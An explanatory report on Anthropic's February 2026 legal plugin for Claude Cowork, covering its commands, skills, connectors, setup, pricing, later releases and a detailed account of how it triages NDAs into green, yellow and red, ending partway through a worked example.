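# What Anthropic's February 2026 Claude legal plugin does for in-house legal teams

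## What did Anthropic release, and for whom?

The Claude legal plugin is an open-source package of written instructions for Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. It is for lawyers who work inside companies, and it lets Claude sort incoming confidentiality agreements, review contracts against a company's preferred terms, look up existing agreements with a supplier, draft standard replies and prepare briefings. Anthropic published it on 30 January 2026 as one of 11 plugins for Cowork, a desktop application in which Claude carries out office tasks on a user's own files. The launch post, Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, describes the legal plugin in one line: "Review documents, flag risks, and track compliance".

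### Lawyers inside a company

An in-house legal team consists of lawyers whose only client is their employer. Companies also hire law firms, which serve many clients, as "outside counsel" for lawsuits, large deals and specialist questions. Most in-house teams are small. In the Association of Corporate Counsel's *2025 ACC Law Department Management Benchmarking Report*, a survey of 395 legal departments in 34 countries, the median department had five lawyers, one paralegal and one administrator. In companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, the median was two lawyers. Those companies typically had no legal operations staff, the people who run a department's software and processes, so the lawyers have to handle any new tool themselves. Companies with revenue of $20 billion or more had a median of 70 lawyers.

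Major, Lindsey & Africa's *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (2026) gave a median of 367 employees per in-house lawyer, up from 300. Some of that rise may come from a different mix of respondents, and the firm recruits lawyers, so it has an interest in departments looking short of staff. In a survey by the Corporate Legal Operations Consortium, a trade body, 63 percent of departments had rising regulatory workloads and 53 percent named contracts as a growing strain, according to Above the Law's *Corporate Legal Departments Are Done Subsidizing Biglaw's Business Model* (2026).

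Much of an in-house legal team's work comes as small requests from other departments. A salesperson wants a confidentiality agreement signed before showing a prospect the product. Purchasing forwards a software supplier's contract that it needs closed by the end of the quarter. A former customer asks what personal data the company holds, and privacy law sets a deadline for the answer. Someone in marketing asks, an hour before publication, whether a blog post may show a client's logo.

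Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, described the routine in an interview that Anthropic (2025) published eight weeks before the plugin. A request came in by email or on Slack, a workplace chat program. Pike read the document, added comments and went back to the colleague, and two or three more rounds usually followed. In Legal Business' *‘I absolutely rely on Claude’*, Pike said one privacy impact assessment, a written check of what a new product does with personal data, took two to three hours before the team had Claude. Pike speaks for the vendor, so the time savings in these interviews need better evidence, but his description of the workload agrees with the surveys.

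### NDAs, playbooks and redlines

The salesperson's confidentiality agreement is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which one or both sides promise to keep shared information secret. A software company might sign one with a bank before showing the bank an unreleased product. NDAs tend to be similar. They usually contain the same exceptions, which lawyers call carveouts, such as those for information that is already public or that the recipient developed independently. This similarity makes it practical to triage NDAs, or sort them by how much legal attention each one needs.

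A playbook records the contract terms a company prefers, the terms it will accept and the terms that need a senior decision, so that its legal team can sort and negotiate contracts consistently. Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the plugin's introductory README file, includes a sample playbook, according to a copy from June 2026. The company in the sample prefers a mutual liability cap, which limits what either side can owe the other to 12 months' fees, but it will accept a cap of 6 to 24 months' fees. A contract with no cap is an escalation trigger, which means the matter goes to a more senior lawyer or to outside counsel.

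A redline is a proposed change to contract wording, shown against the original. Suppose the software supplier's draft limits its liability to three months' fees. The customer's lawyer strikes out "three", writes "twelve" next to it, and returns the draft with both words visible so the supplier can see the proposed change.

### Cowork and the parts of a plugin

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 as an extension of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, according to the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi in LawSites' *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be the Opening Salvo* (2026). The user gives Claude access to a folder on the computer and sets a task. Claude plans the steps, then reads, edits and creates files in that folder until the task is done. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) gave the example of a worker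 using Cowork to summarise newly downloaded business documents.

A plugin fits Cowork to one kind of work. It is a bundle that the user installs in one go, and the legal plugin has three main kinds of part:

- A skill is a text file of instructions that Claude loads when a task matches the file's description. The plugin's `nda-triage` skill, for example, holds the criteria for screening an NDA and the rules for classifying it.
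- A command is an action that the user starts by typing a slash and a name. A lawyer who types `/triage-nda` and uploads an agreement starts the screening.
- A connector is a link through which Claude reaches another program. With a connector to Box, a file storage service, Claude can search for the company's earlier contract with the same supplier. Connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for such links.

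To handle the salesperson's request, the lawyer might save the prospect's NDA and type `/triage-nda`. Claude would load the triage skill, compare the agreement's terms with the NDA section of the playbook, and return a classification with the points that need attention. The lawyer would then decide whether to sign, negotiate or read the whole agreement.

All of these parts are files that a user can open and edit. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* quotes Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, who called the plugin "effectively a set of prompts". He said that anyone could download the prompts and use them with another company's language model, and that law firms already had similar ones in other tools. In his view, the difference was that Cowork can read files on the local computer and could connect to a firm's other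 systems. The plugin's five command files, six skill files, settings and documentation fit that description. Anthropic included no new model and no library of statutes or court decisions. The quality of an answer therefore depends on the Claude model in use, the plugin's instructions, and whatever playbook and documents the company adds.

### Four groups of users, five commands

Anthropic names four groups of in-house staff as the intended users. Commercial counsel negotiate contracts, manage supplier agreements and support deals. Product counsel review new products, write terms of service and privacy policies, and handle intellectual property questions. Privacy and compliance staff follow data protection rules, review the agreements that govern what a supplier may do with personal data, and answer people's questions about their own data. Litigation support staff prepare documents and case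 briefings for lawsuits and send discovery holds, which are notices that employees must keep anything that may become evidence. In a department of two lawyers, the same person may do all four kinds of work.

The plugin gives them five commands, which Anthropic describes both in the README and on the product page, Anthropic's *Legal*:

- `/review-contract` compares a contract with the playbook clause by clause, flags the clauses green, yellow or red, and suggests redlines.
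- `/triage-nda` sorts an incoming NDA into green for standard approval, yellow for review of specific issues, or red for full legal review.
- `/vendor-check` looks up a company's existing agreements with a named supplier, including their expiry dates and key terms.
- `/brief` prepares a morning summary, a research note on a legal question, or a rapid briefing on a developing incident.
- `/respond` drafts a reply to a common type of inquiry, such as a request for personal data, from the company's own templates.

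Commercial counsel get the most from this list, since three of the five commands deal with contracts and suppliers. Privacy and litigation staff can use `/respond` for data requests and discovery holds, and privacy staff also have a compliance skill. Product counsel have no command of their own, so for a product launch or a new privacy policy they would have to use `/brief` or ordinary requests to Claude.

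The `/brief` command produces internal summaries for the legal team, and none of the plugin's five commands writes a court filing. Anthropic's product page offers help to "draft legal briefs", which could mislead a litigator because in American courts a brief is a written argument to a judge.

Anthropic also narrows the audience in its notices to users. The sample playbook reflects American legal positions, with Delaware, New York and California as its jurisdictions, and Anthropic tells teams elsewhere to rewrite it for their own law before relying on the analysis. Anthropic also says that the plugin does not provide legal advice and that licensed attorneys should review all of its output. A small business with no lawyer is therefore outside the intended audience.

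In practice, even fewer people could use the plugin at launch. Plugins were a "research preview", an early version open to paying Claude users. The Australian lawyers Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage tested the legal plugin in *AI and the legal profession* and found that Cowork at first ran only on Apple computers, an obstacle for departments that use Windows. Anthropic released a Windows version soon afterwards. Kozaris and colleagues called the plugin a "starter kit" and judged it well executed for an early-stage product, but they doubted that a legal team without technical support would get much value from it in the short term.

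Anthropic described all 11 plugins as "built and used by our own team". That is plausible for the legal plugin because, according to Pike's interview, Anthropic's lawyers were writing skills for NDAs and supplier agreements and having Claude suggest wording from their commercial playbook. But the interview predates the release, so it can't show how closely the published files match the ones those lawyers used.

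### The release date

Accounts disagree about when the plugin came out. Kozaris and colleagues give 2 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026), on Wednesday 4 February, referred to capabilities that Anthropic had "rolled out this week", which would also put the release on Monday the 2nd at the earliest.

Contemporary reports support a launch date of Friday 30 January. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) appeared that day and listed legal plugins that "review documents and flag compliance risks" among the 11 launched. SiliconANGLE reported the launch that evening. Ambrogi and Goodman, who both write for lawyers, give the same date.

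The legal trade press picked up the news on Monday 2 February. Artificial Lawyer (2026), a widely read legal technology news site, ran the headline "Anthropic Moves Into Legal Tech" that day. It also covered a new Claude connector from the legal research start-up Midpage, but Midpage launched that itself. None of these outlets reports a separate Anthropic release on the 2nd. The later date probably spread because, for lawyers in London or Sydney, Monday was the first working day after Friday's announcement in the US.

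### Why a modest release became widely known

Ambrogi called it "a rather simple plugin", and it might have interested only specialists if share prices had not fallen on Tuesday 3 February. Reuters, which is part of Thomson Reuters, reported the day's losses in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18 percent; RELX, which owns the rival LexisNexis, 14 percent; Wolters Kluwer about 13 percent; and the online legal service LegalZoom 19.7 percent. Some investors blamed Anthropic's plugins, although the sector was already sliding and Thomson Reuters shares had dropped about 22 percent during 2025.

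This report calls the product the February plugin, despite its January date, because of the attention it received that week. The name also distinguishes it from a much larger release on 12 May 2026, when Anthropic brought out 12 more legal plugins and more than 20 new connectors. Each of the May plugins is for a particular practice area or role, such as employment law or litigation, and begins with a setup interview about the team's playbook and escalation chain, according to Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*. With the February plugin, the lawyers have to write those preferences into a settings file themselves.

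## How does it reach a legal team, and how is it set up?

Anthropic distributes the February plugin as a folder of text and settings files, which Claude reads when a lawyer gives it a task. A June 2026 copy of *Knowledge Work Plugins*, Anthropic's README for the whole collection, describes the parts of every plugin as "markdown and JSON, no code". Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists, and JSON is a common format for settings. *Anthropic legal plugin*, a blog post by the software vendor UseJunior, reports that the files carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies copy, alter and republish them.

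### Inside the folder

Besides the README, the folder as Anthropic first laid it out has four parts:

- The manifest, `plugin.json`, identifies the plugin to Cowork. It holds a name, a description and an author, according to Microsoft's *Cowork plugin development*, a guide to converting Claude plugins for Microsoft 365.
- The connector settings, `.mcp.json`, list the outside services that Claude may reach.
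- The `commands` folder holds five text files, one for each slash command.
- The `skills` folder holds six text files. `contract-review` covers comparison with the playbook, and `nda-triage` covers the screening of NDAs. `compliance` deals with European and Californian privacy law and with requests for personal data. `canned-responses` explains how to manage reply templates and when a template is the wrong answer. `legal-risk-assessment` contains a scale for grading risks, and `meeting-briefing` a method for preparing meetings and tracking what people agreed to do.

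A command file sets out a procedure, and a skill file holds the knowledge the procedure uses. The names are easy to mix up because `/triage-nda` is the command and `nda-triage` is the skill. Anthropic mistakenly reverses the words in the command in its May 2026 deployment guide for legal teams.

Each skill file opens with a short header, which Claude uses to decide whether the skill fits the task. In a copy of Anthropic's *contract-review* skill from 19 February 2026, the header gives the skill's name and lists supplier contracts, customer agreements and any other commercial agreement that needs clause-by-clause analysis as occasions for using it. Several pages of instructions follow the header. A lawyer can upload a supplier's contract and ask what is wrong with it, and Claude can apply the skill without the lawyer typing a command.

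### From a typed command to an answer

Suppose a lawyer wants to review the software supplier's contract that purchasing needs closed by the end of the quarter. With the instructions in Anthropic's *review-contract*, in a copy from May 2026, and the plugin's README, the review runs roughly like this:

1. The lawyer types `/review-contract` and uploads the contract, pastes its text or gives a web address. The text of the command file becomes part of Claude's instructions for the task.
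2. Claude asks which side the company is on, when the deal must close, which issues matter most and whether there is any business background, such as the size of the deal. If the lawyer answers only some of these questions, Claude goes ahead and notes its assumptions.
3. Claude looks for the company's playbook in the settings file.
4. Claude compares the contract with the playbook one clause at a time, using the criteria in the `contract-review` skill.
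5. Claude returns the flagged clauses with suggested wording, and the lawyer decides what to send back to the supplier.

These steps are written in prose, and no program in the folder enforces them. Claude could therefore skip or misread a step, whereas conventional software runs the same checks in the same order every time. The advantage of prose is that a lawyer can add a sixth step by writing a sentence.

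On 24 February 2026, Anthropic added structured forms for users to fill in when they start a slash command, as *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026) announced. In Cowork, a command's full name now includes the plugin's name, as in `/legal:review-contract`.

### Installation, plans and price

In February, lawyers could install the plugin by opening the Claude desktop app, starting a Cowork session and searching for "Legal" in the plugin directory, according to a 6 February copy of Plugins for Cowork, an unofficial directory. The steps are much the same in the current version, where the user opens the "Customize" menu, chooses "Plugins" and then "Discover", and adds the plugin.

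Installing the plugin in Claude Code takes two commands. The first, `claude plugin marketplace add anthropics/knowledge-work-plugins`, adds Anthropic's plugin collection as a source (a "marketplace" in Anthropic's terms). The second, `claude plugin install legal@knowledge-work-plugins`, installs the legal plugin from it. Few lawyers would choose this route, but it suits a company whose engineers set up tools for other departments.

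The files are free, so the cost is the Claude subscription. Pro, the cheapest paid plan, costs $20 a month, according to *Claude for Legal Teams*, a post by Nanonets, another vendor. Anthropic's help page *Use plugins in Claude*, from late November 2026, lists Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise as the plans that include plugins. Team and Enterprise add the controls a company needs to manage plugins centrally. In April, a Premium seat on the Team plan cost $150 a month, or $100 a month with annual billing, and Enterprise required at least 20 seats, according to *Admin Setup*, from the unofficial guide Claude for Operators. A department of two lawyers could try the plugin on Pro for $40 a month, but without central control over it.

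### From one computer to a whole department

At launch, Cowork saved plugins on the user's machine, so each lawyer in a department had to install the plugin separately. If one lawyer corrected a skill file, the others kept the old version. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in the launch post and promised better sharing across organisations "in the weeks ahead".

The first improvement came on 24 February, when Anthropic let administrators create private marketplaces, choose which users received a plugin and install it for them automatically. But a 31 March copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* still described a single switch that turned Cowork and all its plugins on or off for the whole organisation. The page may have been out of date, or some customers may not yet have had the new controls.

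Claude now saves an installed plugin to the user's account. The same installation works in Cowork, Claude Code and ordinary chat, including chat in a web browser, so a lawyer no longer needs the desktop app to use the plugin. Chat can't run sub-agents, which are helpers that Claude assigns to part of a task, or hooks, which are actions that start automatically. The February plugin's original folder contains neither, so its commands and skills should all work in chat.

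A lawyer on a Team or Enterprise plan can share a plugin with specific colleagues once an owner of the organisation's account has allowed sharing. Colleagues can use the plugin but not edit it, and they receive updates automatically. Users can't share a plugin they installed from a marketplace, so a team that wants to share its own version of the legal plugin has to upload an adapted copy first. The team can also publish that copy to the organisation's library, where an owner may review it before anyone else can install it.

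Owners have firmer controls, which Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* sets out. For each plugin they choose one of four settings:

| Setting | Effect for staff |
|---|---|
| Required | Claude installs the plugin, and staff can't turn it off |
| Installed by default | Claude installs the plugin, and staff can turn it off |
| Available to install | Staff can find the plugin and add it themselves |
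| Not available | Staff can't see or add the plugin |

On the Enterprise plan the owner can vary the setting by group, for example by requiring the plugin for the legal department and hiding it from sales. Someone who belongs to two groups gets the more permissive setting. Anthropic cautions that the groups are not a security boundary, so a company that wants to keep the plugin away from non-lawyers should make it unavailable to everyone and then grant access to the legal group. Staff can't edit a plugin that the organisation manages. That keeps the instructions uniform, but a lawyer who spots a mistake in a skill file has to ask someone else to fix it.

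### The settings file, `legal.local.md`

Every company that downloads the plugin gets the same files. A company puts its own preferences in a separate text file named `legal.local.md`. This file holds the company's contract playbook, its standard NDA terms, and either its reply templates or directions to where they are stored.

For contracts, the file lists a standard position, an acceptable range and an escalation trigger under each type of clause. In Anthropic's sample, a one-year term is standard, a longer term is acceptable if the company can leave after the initial period, and automatic renewal without a notice period triggers escalation. Entries don't have to follow this format exactly. The sample entry for ownership of intellectual property has no acceptable range, and the entry for data protection lists requirements instead of a range. Claude reads the file as text, so a team can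 write "ask the finance director" under a heading without needing a special field.

Where the playbook file goes depends on the application. In Cowork, the lawyer saves it in any folder they have shared with Cowork, and Claude finds it there. Cowork can't read other folders, so a playbook saved elsewhere has no effect. In Claude Code, the file belongs in the project's `.claude` folder. Anthropic's README gives no location for ordinary chat, so a lawyer there would probably have to attach the playbook to the conversation.

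If Claude finds no playbook during a contract review, it is instructed to tell the user and offer either to help write one, going through the main clause types, or to do a generic review against widely accepted commercial standards. NDA triage similarly falls back to market defaults, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Triage Nda* listing. A team can therefore use the plugin on its first day, but a green flag from a generic review means only that a clause is common in the market, not that the company has decided to accept it.

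Keeping the playbook preferences in `legal.local.md`, outside the plugin, prevents updates from overwriting them. New versions of the plugin arrive automatically, and Cowork warns users before an update overwrites their edits to the plugin's own files, according to Anthropic's installation guide.

Because of this separation, an owner who installs the plugin for 20 lawyers hasn't given them a playbook, and each lawyer might be working from a different copy of the file or from none. The team can keep a single `legal.local.md` in a synchronised folder that every lawyer shares with Cowork. Alternatively, it can write the company's positions into the skill files, as Anthropic suggests for company background in general, and distribute the adapted plugin through a private marketplace. The second method gives everyone the same text, but the legal team then has to add Anthropic's later improvements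 to its own version.

### American defaults

Anthropic warns that the positions in the sample playbook are American and that teams elsewhere must adapt the file, giving the European Union, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia as examples. It asks teams to substitute the legal requirements, standard contract terms and compliance obligations of their own jurisdiction, so changing the governing-law entry is not enough. In the sample, that entry leaves the preferred jurisdiction blank and already accepts the laws of England and Wales, New York, Delaware and California. A Dutch company needs a Dutch lawyer to go through every position in the file.

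The warning matters most to a foreign team that hasn't written a playbook. Without one, Claude would use general commercial standards, and the instructions for that fallback don't tie those standards to the team's country. Such a team should write the playbook before it reviews any real contract.

### Connectors to email, files and chat

The README lists five preset connectors: Slack; Box and Egnyte, which store files; Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the internal wiki Confluence; and Microsoft 365, for email, calendars and documents.

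A company can choose which products the plugin works with. CTO4AI's *Claude Cowork supports plugins* explains that Anthropic's plugin files often contain placeholders, such as `~~chat` and `~~cloud storage`, which stand for whichever product a company uses. A company that stores its contracts elsewhere can change the entry in `.mcp.json`. `CONNECTORS.md` lists further options, including contract management software and electronic signature services.

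Installing the plugin doesn't connect any of these services. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner first adds the connector for the organisation, and each lawyer then signs in with their own account. Connectors to document stores follow the lawyer's existing permissions, so Claude can't open a folder that is closed to the lawyer. Cowork's connectors work through Anthropic's cloud, so a company's own document server must accept connections from Anthropic over the public internet. A server behind a company firewall may need changes to allow this.

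The plugin still works when a connector is missing. Claude's instructions are to note the gap and suggest a manual check. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a plugin's skills load whether or not the user connects anything.

Some commands need connectors more than others. `/review-contract` and `/triage-nda` need only the agreement, which the lawyer can upload. `/vendor-check` searches a company's connected systems for existing agreements, so it has little to search if nothing is connected. The morning summary from `/brief` depends on email, chat and the calendar. A small department can start with NDAs and contracts the day it installs the plugin and set up the connectors later.

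### Interviews, Word and hosted agents

Anthropic changed the setup with the May suite. The opening interview now covers the team's attitude to risk and its house style, as well as the playbook and the escalation chain. A text file called the "practice profile" replaces `legal.local.md`. The suite is also stricter about a missing playbook. Anthropic's instructions for reviewing supplier agreements require Claude to read the practice profile before the contract, and to tell the lawyer if the profile is missing or still contains placeholders. Under the February plugin's instructions, Claude offers a generic review when there is no playbook.

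Setup still takes work. Anthropic's product lead advised lawyers "don't use it out of the box" and urged them to add their own playbooks, according to Terms.Law's *Claude for Legal Review*, which quotes coverage of the launch. In February, Anthropic addressed the plugin only to in-house legal staff, but the intended audience may have widened since then. Hassid (2026), in *Claude for Legal*, told small business owners that the setup for the contracts plugin includes a "Non-lawyer" option.

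Demand probably encouraged the larger release. Anthropic said that legal professionals had become the most engaged group of office workers using Cowork, but it published no usage figures with the claim. LawNext's *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026) judged that this engagement had likely sped up the company's push into law.

By May, lawyers could also use Claude through add-ins for Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint. The May plugins run in these add-ins as well as in Cowork. In Word, Claude enters its redlines as tracked changes, which the lawyer can accept or reject. In Outlook, it flags incoming contract requests and drafts replies. Claude keeps the context from one program to the next, so it can turn a finished redline into a cover note without the lawyer having to explain the context again.

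In February, lawyers had to adopt Cowork or Claude Code before they could use the plugin. Anthropic's deployment guide reflects the change since then, describing pilots in which legal teams start with skills and plugins, move on to the Microsoft add-ins, and adopt Cowork near the end, when they are ready for work that spans many files.

Hosted agents are for larger volumes of work. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs an agent on its own servers and the customer connects it to its internal systems, so nobody has to open an application and type a command. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that triages thousands of incoming NDAs. It offers the commercial, corporate, litigation and product plugins from the May suite as hosted agents, with the same instructions and skills as the desktop versions, according to a copy of Anthropic's README for the suite. Setup requires engineers, which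 rules it out for most departments with two lawyers and no technical staff.

### Ready-made tools from October

On 28 October 2026 Anthropic released a gallery of legal "artifacts", interactive tools such as trackers and dashboards that open inside Claude. In the five months after the May release, legal teams had most often asked for simpler setup and easier ways to work with colleagues, according to Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026). This suggests that even with the interview, many teams had to do more preparation than they wanted.

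An artifact opens with a worked example, so a lawyer can see the finished result before adding any documents. The announcement describes six:

- Cite check compares a legal document with its sources and flags misquotations, wrong page numbers and sources that don't support the claim.
- Jurisdiction survey matrix sets out how several countries or states treat one legal topic.
- Matter board gathers open matters from emails, engagement letters or spreadsheets and shows who owns each one and what is due next.
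- Playbook deviation board finds clauses that differ from the company's standard terms and sends them to the person who approves exceptions.
- Regulatory horizon scan places upcoming rules on a timeline and ranks them by their effect on the business.
- Tabular review builds a table of chosen terms from a set of contracts, with links to the exact wording.

The playbook deviation board is most similar to the February plugin's `/review-contract`. Both compare agreements with a playbook, but the board can cover a set of contracts and sends each exception to its approver. The February command gives its analysis to the lawyer, who has to share it with colleagues. Teams can also share an artifact with other departments, clients or outside partners.

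Anthropic says it has added more than 60 legal connectors since May. A 23 November copy of its product page, *Claude for legal teams*, presents the artifacts before the plugins.

### Whether Anthropic still offers and maintains the February plugin

Anthropic still offered the February plugin in November 2026. A copy of its listing from 10 November describes the original five commands and the playbook in a local settings file. The plugin belongs to the Knowledge Work marketplace, which Anthropic includes by default, but users have to add the separate Legal marketplace that contains the May suite. A lawyer who opens the plugin page for the first time may therefore see the older product first.

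Anthropic kept changing the plugin's files after launch. By April it had turned the `/triage-nda` command into a skill. The header in that month's copy of Anthropic's *triage-nda* lists when to use it, such as when a new NDA arrives from the sales team, so Claude can load the procedure without a typed command. An unofficial overview from the same month, Claude World's *Anthropic knowledge work plugins overview*, listed six skills and seven commands. In May, a copy republished by a third party was numbered version 1.2.0 and had nine skills. Panaversity's *The Legal Operations Revolution*, a course from that month, listed nine commands, which would make sense if Anthropic had merged skills and commands by then.

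The README was out of date in June and still showed five command files and six skill files, so the plugin's own page in Claude is a better place for a team to check what it has installed.

There is less evidence of maintenance after the spring. Claude Marketplaces, an outside directory, lists its NDA triage entry as last updated on 21 August 2026, but that date could refer to a change anywhere in Anthropic's collection. Since May, Anthropic has added most new features to the newer suite, the connectors and the artifacts. The February plugin is best understood as a starting point that Anthropic still supports but no longer builds its legal products around.

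A team setting up Claude for the first time can choose either generation. The February plugin suits a small department that wants one installation and one short settings file for general work. The May suite suits lawyers who want a guided setup, separate tools for employment or privacy law, or Claude inside Word. A company that installs both would have to update two files whenever its NDA policy changes. Both versions sort NDAs into green, yellow and red, but the May suite's skill, Anthropic's *NDA Review*, takes its settings from the practice profile, while the February version uses `legal.local.md`.

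## How does it triage confidentiality agreements?

When a lawyer types `/triage-nda`, Claude checks an incoming NDA against ten criteria, rates it green, yellow or red, and recommends who should handle it next. The aim is to spare lawyers from reading every routine agreement the sales team forwards. Jenn McCarron, a former head of legal operations at Netflix who co-founded Contracts.ai, told Bloomberg Government that other vendors already offered NDA triage but that few Fortune 500 companies used it.

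The procedure has six steps: accept the document, load the playbook, screen the agreement, classify it, write a report and suggest where to send it. Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* (2026) sets out the criteria and colour rules. Anthropic appears not to have changed the colour rules or suggested response times since launch. They are the same in the copy of the skill labelled 30 January and in a copy of the later version marked as last updated on 21 August 2026.

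### Loading the agreement and the playbook

Claude accepts an NDA as a PDF, Word file, web address or pasted text, and asks for the document if the lawyer hasn't supplied one. It then looks in `legal.local.md` for the company's NDA rules. Anthropic expects those rules to state whether an NDA must bind both sides, how long it may last, which carveouts it needs, which clauses the company refuses and any other requirements the company has.

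If the company has no such rules, Claude uses market-standard defaults and must say so in its report. By default, an NDA should bind both sides unless only the company is disclosing information. It should last two to three years, or up to five for trade secrets (valuable business information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it secret).

### The ten criteria

Claude then checks the NDA against these criteria:

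| Criterion | What Claude looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Structure | A mutual or one-way NDA, whichever suits the relationship, in a document of its own |
| 2. Definition of confidential information | A reasonable scope, workable marking rules and the standard exceptions |
| 3. Recipient's duties | Reasonable care, use only for the stated purpose, and disclosure only to people who need to know |
| 4. Standard carveouts | All five standard exceptions |
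| 5. Permitted disclosures | Permission to share with employees, contractors and advisers, with affiliates if the purpose requires it, and with authorities where the law demands it |
| 6. Term | An agreement of 1–3 years, with duties that continue for 2–5 years afterwards, or longer for trade secrets |
| 7. Return and destruction | A duty to return or destroy the information, with an exception for copies that the law or backup policies require |
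| 8. Remedies | Court orders to stop a breach, no damages fixed in advance, and the same remedies for both sides |
| 9. Problem clauses | No restrictions or rights that go beyond confidentiality |
| 10. Governing law | An established commercial jurisdiction, courts in the same or a related place, and no compulsory arbitration |

In a mutual NDA, both companies promise to keep each other's secrets, while in a one-way or "unilateral" NDA only the recipient of the information makes that promise. Mondaq's *One-Way NDA vs. Mutual NDA for Life Sciences and Other Technology Companies* associates one-way agreements with contractors and vendors, and mutual ones with joint ventures and merger talks. Claude also has to confirm that the NDA isn't a section of a larger contract, because other parts of that contract could change the section's effect.

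Marking rules require the disclosing company to label information as confidential if it wants protection, which can be easy to forget in conversation. An engineer who describes an unreleased feature in a meeting, for example, may have to confirm in writing that it was confidential. Anthropic treats 30 days as the standard period for doing so. Mintz's *Approaching an NDA From the Client's Perspective* (2017), a law firm's checklist, advises companies to make sure they understand and agree with any such duty.

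The survival period is how long the duty of confidentiality continues after the agreement's term ends. If the term is two years and the survival period is three, the recipient must keep information it received on the first day confidential for five years.

The problem clauses in criterion 9 are promises that don't belong in an ordinary NDA. A non-solicitation clause stops a company from recruiting the other side's employees, and a non-compete clause stops it from competing. Exclusivity bars it from holding similar talks with anyone else. A standstill, which is normal in takeover talks, typically stops a would-be buyer from acquiring the target's shares for a time. Claude also looks for clauses that transfer or license intellectual property and audit rights, which let the other company inspect how the recipient handles the information.

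### The five standard carveouts

Without carveouts, an NDA could oblige a company to keep quiet about things it learned elsewhere or worked out itself. Anthropic lists five that every NDA should contain:

- **Public knowledge:** The information is public already, or becomes public through no fault of the recipient. If the other company announces its product at a trade fair, the recipient can talk about it too.
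- **Prior possession:** The recipient already knew the information before the other side disclosed it.
- **Independent development:** The recipient created the same thing without using or referring to the confidential information.
- **Third-party receipt:** The recipient rightfully obtained the information from someone else, who placed no restriction on it.
- **Legal compulsion:** A law, regulation or legal process requires the recipient to disclose the information. The recipient must warn the other side first if the law allows.

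Under the carveout for legal compulsion, unlike the others, the recipient may give the information to a court or regulator but must still keep it from everyone else.

A carveout for independent development matters a great deal to a technology company. For example, its engineers may already be building a fraud detector when a prospective customer describes a similar idea under an NDA. Without the carveout, the customer could later argue that the company took the idea from those talks. Mintz likewise recommends exceptions for information that a company can derive independently or properly obtains from third parties.

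### Residuals clauses

A residuals clause lets the recipient use any confidential information its people remember without consulting notes or copies. A customer's engineer who studies a supplier's design for a week could then use what they remember in another project. Recipients like the clause because they can't erase their employees' memories. It is risky for the disclosing company because a good engineer may remember the most valuable part.

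Anthropic advises resisting residuals clauses. If the other side insists, it says the clause should cover only general ideas, concepts, know-how or techniques that authorised people retain in "unaided memory", grant no intellectual property licence, and exclude trade secrets and patentable information. Elsewhere in the same file, Anthropic writes "patented" instead of "patentable". "Patentable" is safer for a company with a new invention, because patent offices publish granted patents anyway.

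### The rules for green, yellow and red

An NDA must meet all ten green conditions to be green. One of nine listed features is enough for yellow, provided the NDA is "not fundamentally problematic". One of twelve serious defects is enough for red. The table sets out all the rules by subject:

| Subject | Green: all must be true | Yellow: one is enough | Red: one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Mutual, or one-way in the appropriate direction | Minor imbalance in a mutual NDA | One-way when the company requires mutual, or the wrong direction |
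| Definition | Reasonable scope | Broader than preferred but not unreasonable; or workable marking requirements | So broad that it could cover public or independently developed material |
| Carveouts | All standard carveouts | One missing that the parties could easily add | Critical carveouts missing, especially independent development or legal compulsion |
| Length | Term of 1–3 years, survival of 2–5 years | Longer but within the market range, such as a 5-year term or 7-year survival | 10 years or more, or perpetual without a trade secret justification |
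| Residuals | No clause, or a narrow one | A narrow clause covering only unaided memory | A clause so broad that it amounts to a licence |
| Permitted disclosures | Employees, contractors and advisers | | |
| Return and destruction | Exception for legal or compliance copies | No explicit exception | |
| Remedies | No damages fixed in advance | | Damages fixed in advance, or penalties |
| Restrictions | No non-solicitation, non-compete or exclusivity | | Non-solicitation or non-compete; or exclusivity or a standstill without a suitable business context |
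| Governing law | Reasonable jurisdiction | Acceptable but not preferred | Highly unfavourable jurisdiction with compulsory arbitration |
| Other terms | | Unusual but harmless terms, such as a duty to report a possible breach | A transfer or licence of intellectual property; audit rights without reasonable limits; or a document that isn't really an NDA |

These are commercial preferences more than rules of law. Thomson Reuters' *Confidentiality agreements*, for instance, notes that such agreements can run indefinitely, but Anthropic classes a perpetual duty as red unless trade secrets justify it. Claude uses similar colours for the clauses of longer contracts, but with different criteria.

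### One NDA in three versions

Suppose Orchard Software wants to show Harbour Bank an unreleased fraud detector, and the bank sends its own NDA. Orchard's playbook follows the skill's criteria and requires all five carveouts.

In the clean version, both companies promise to protect non-public information they share to assess the product. The agreement lasts two years, and the confidentiality duties continue for three more. Each side may share the information with employees, contractors and advisers who need it, and may keep copies that the law requires. New York law applies, disputes go to New York courts, and either side may ask a judge to stop a breach. The agreement has no residuals clause or restriction on hiring. It meets all ten conditions, so Claude should rate it green.

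Now suppose the bank's form leaves out the carveout for prior possession. If the bank described a fraud pattern in a meeting that Orchard already knew from earlier work, Orchard would have no clear right to keep using what it knew. The form should be rated yellow because adding one sentence would fix the problem and prior possession isn't one of the two carveouts that Anthropic singles out as critical.

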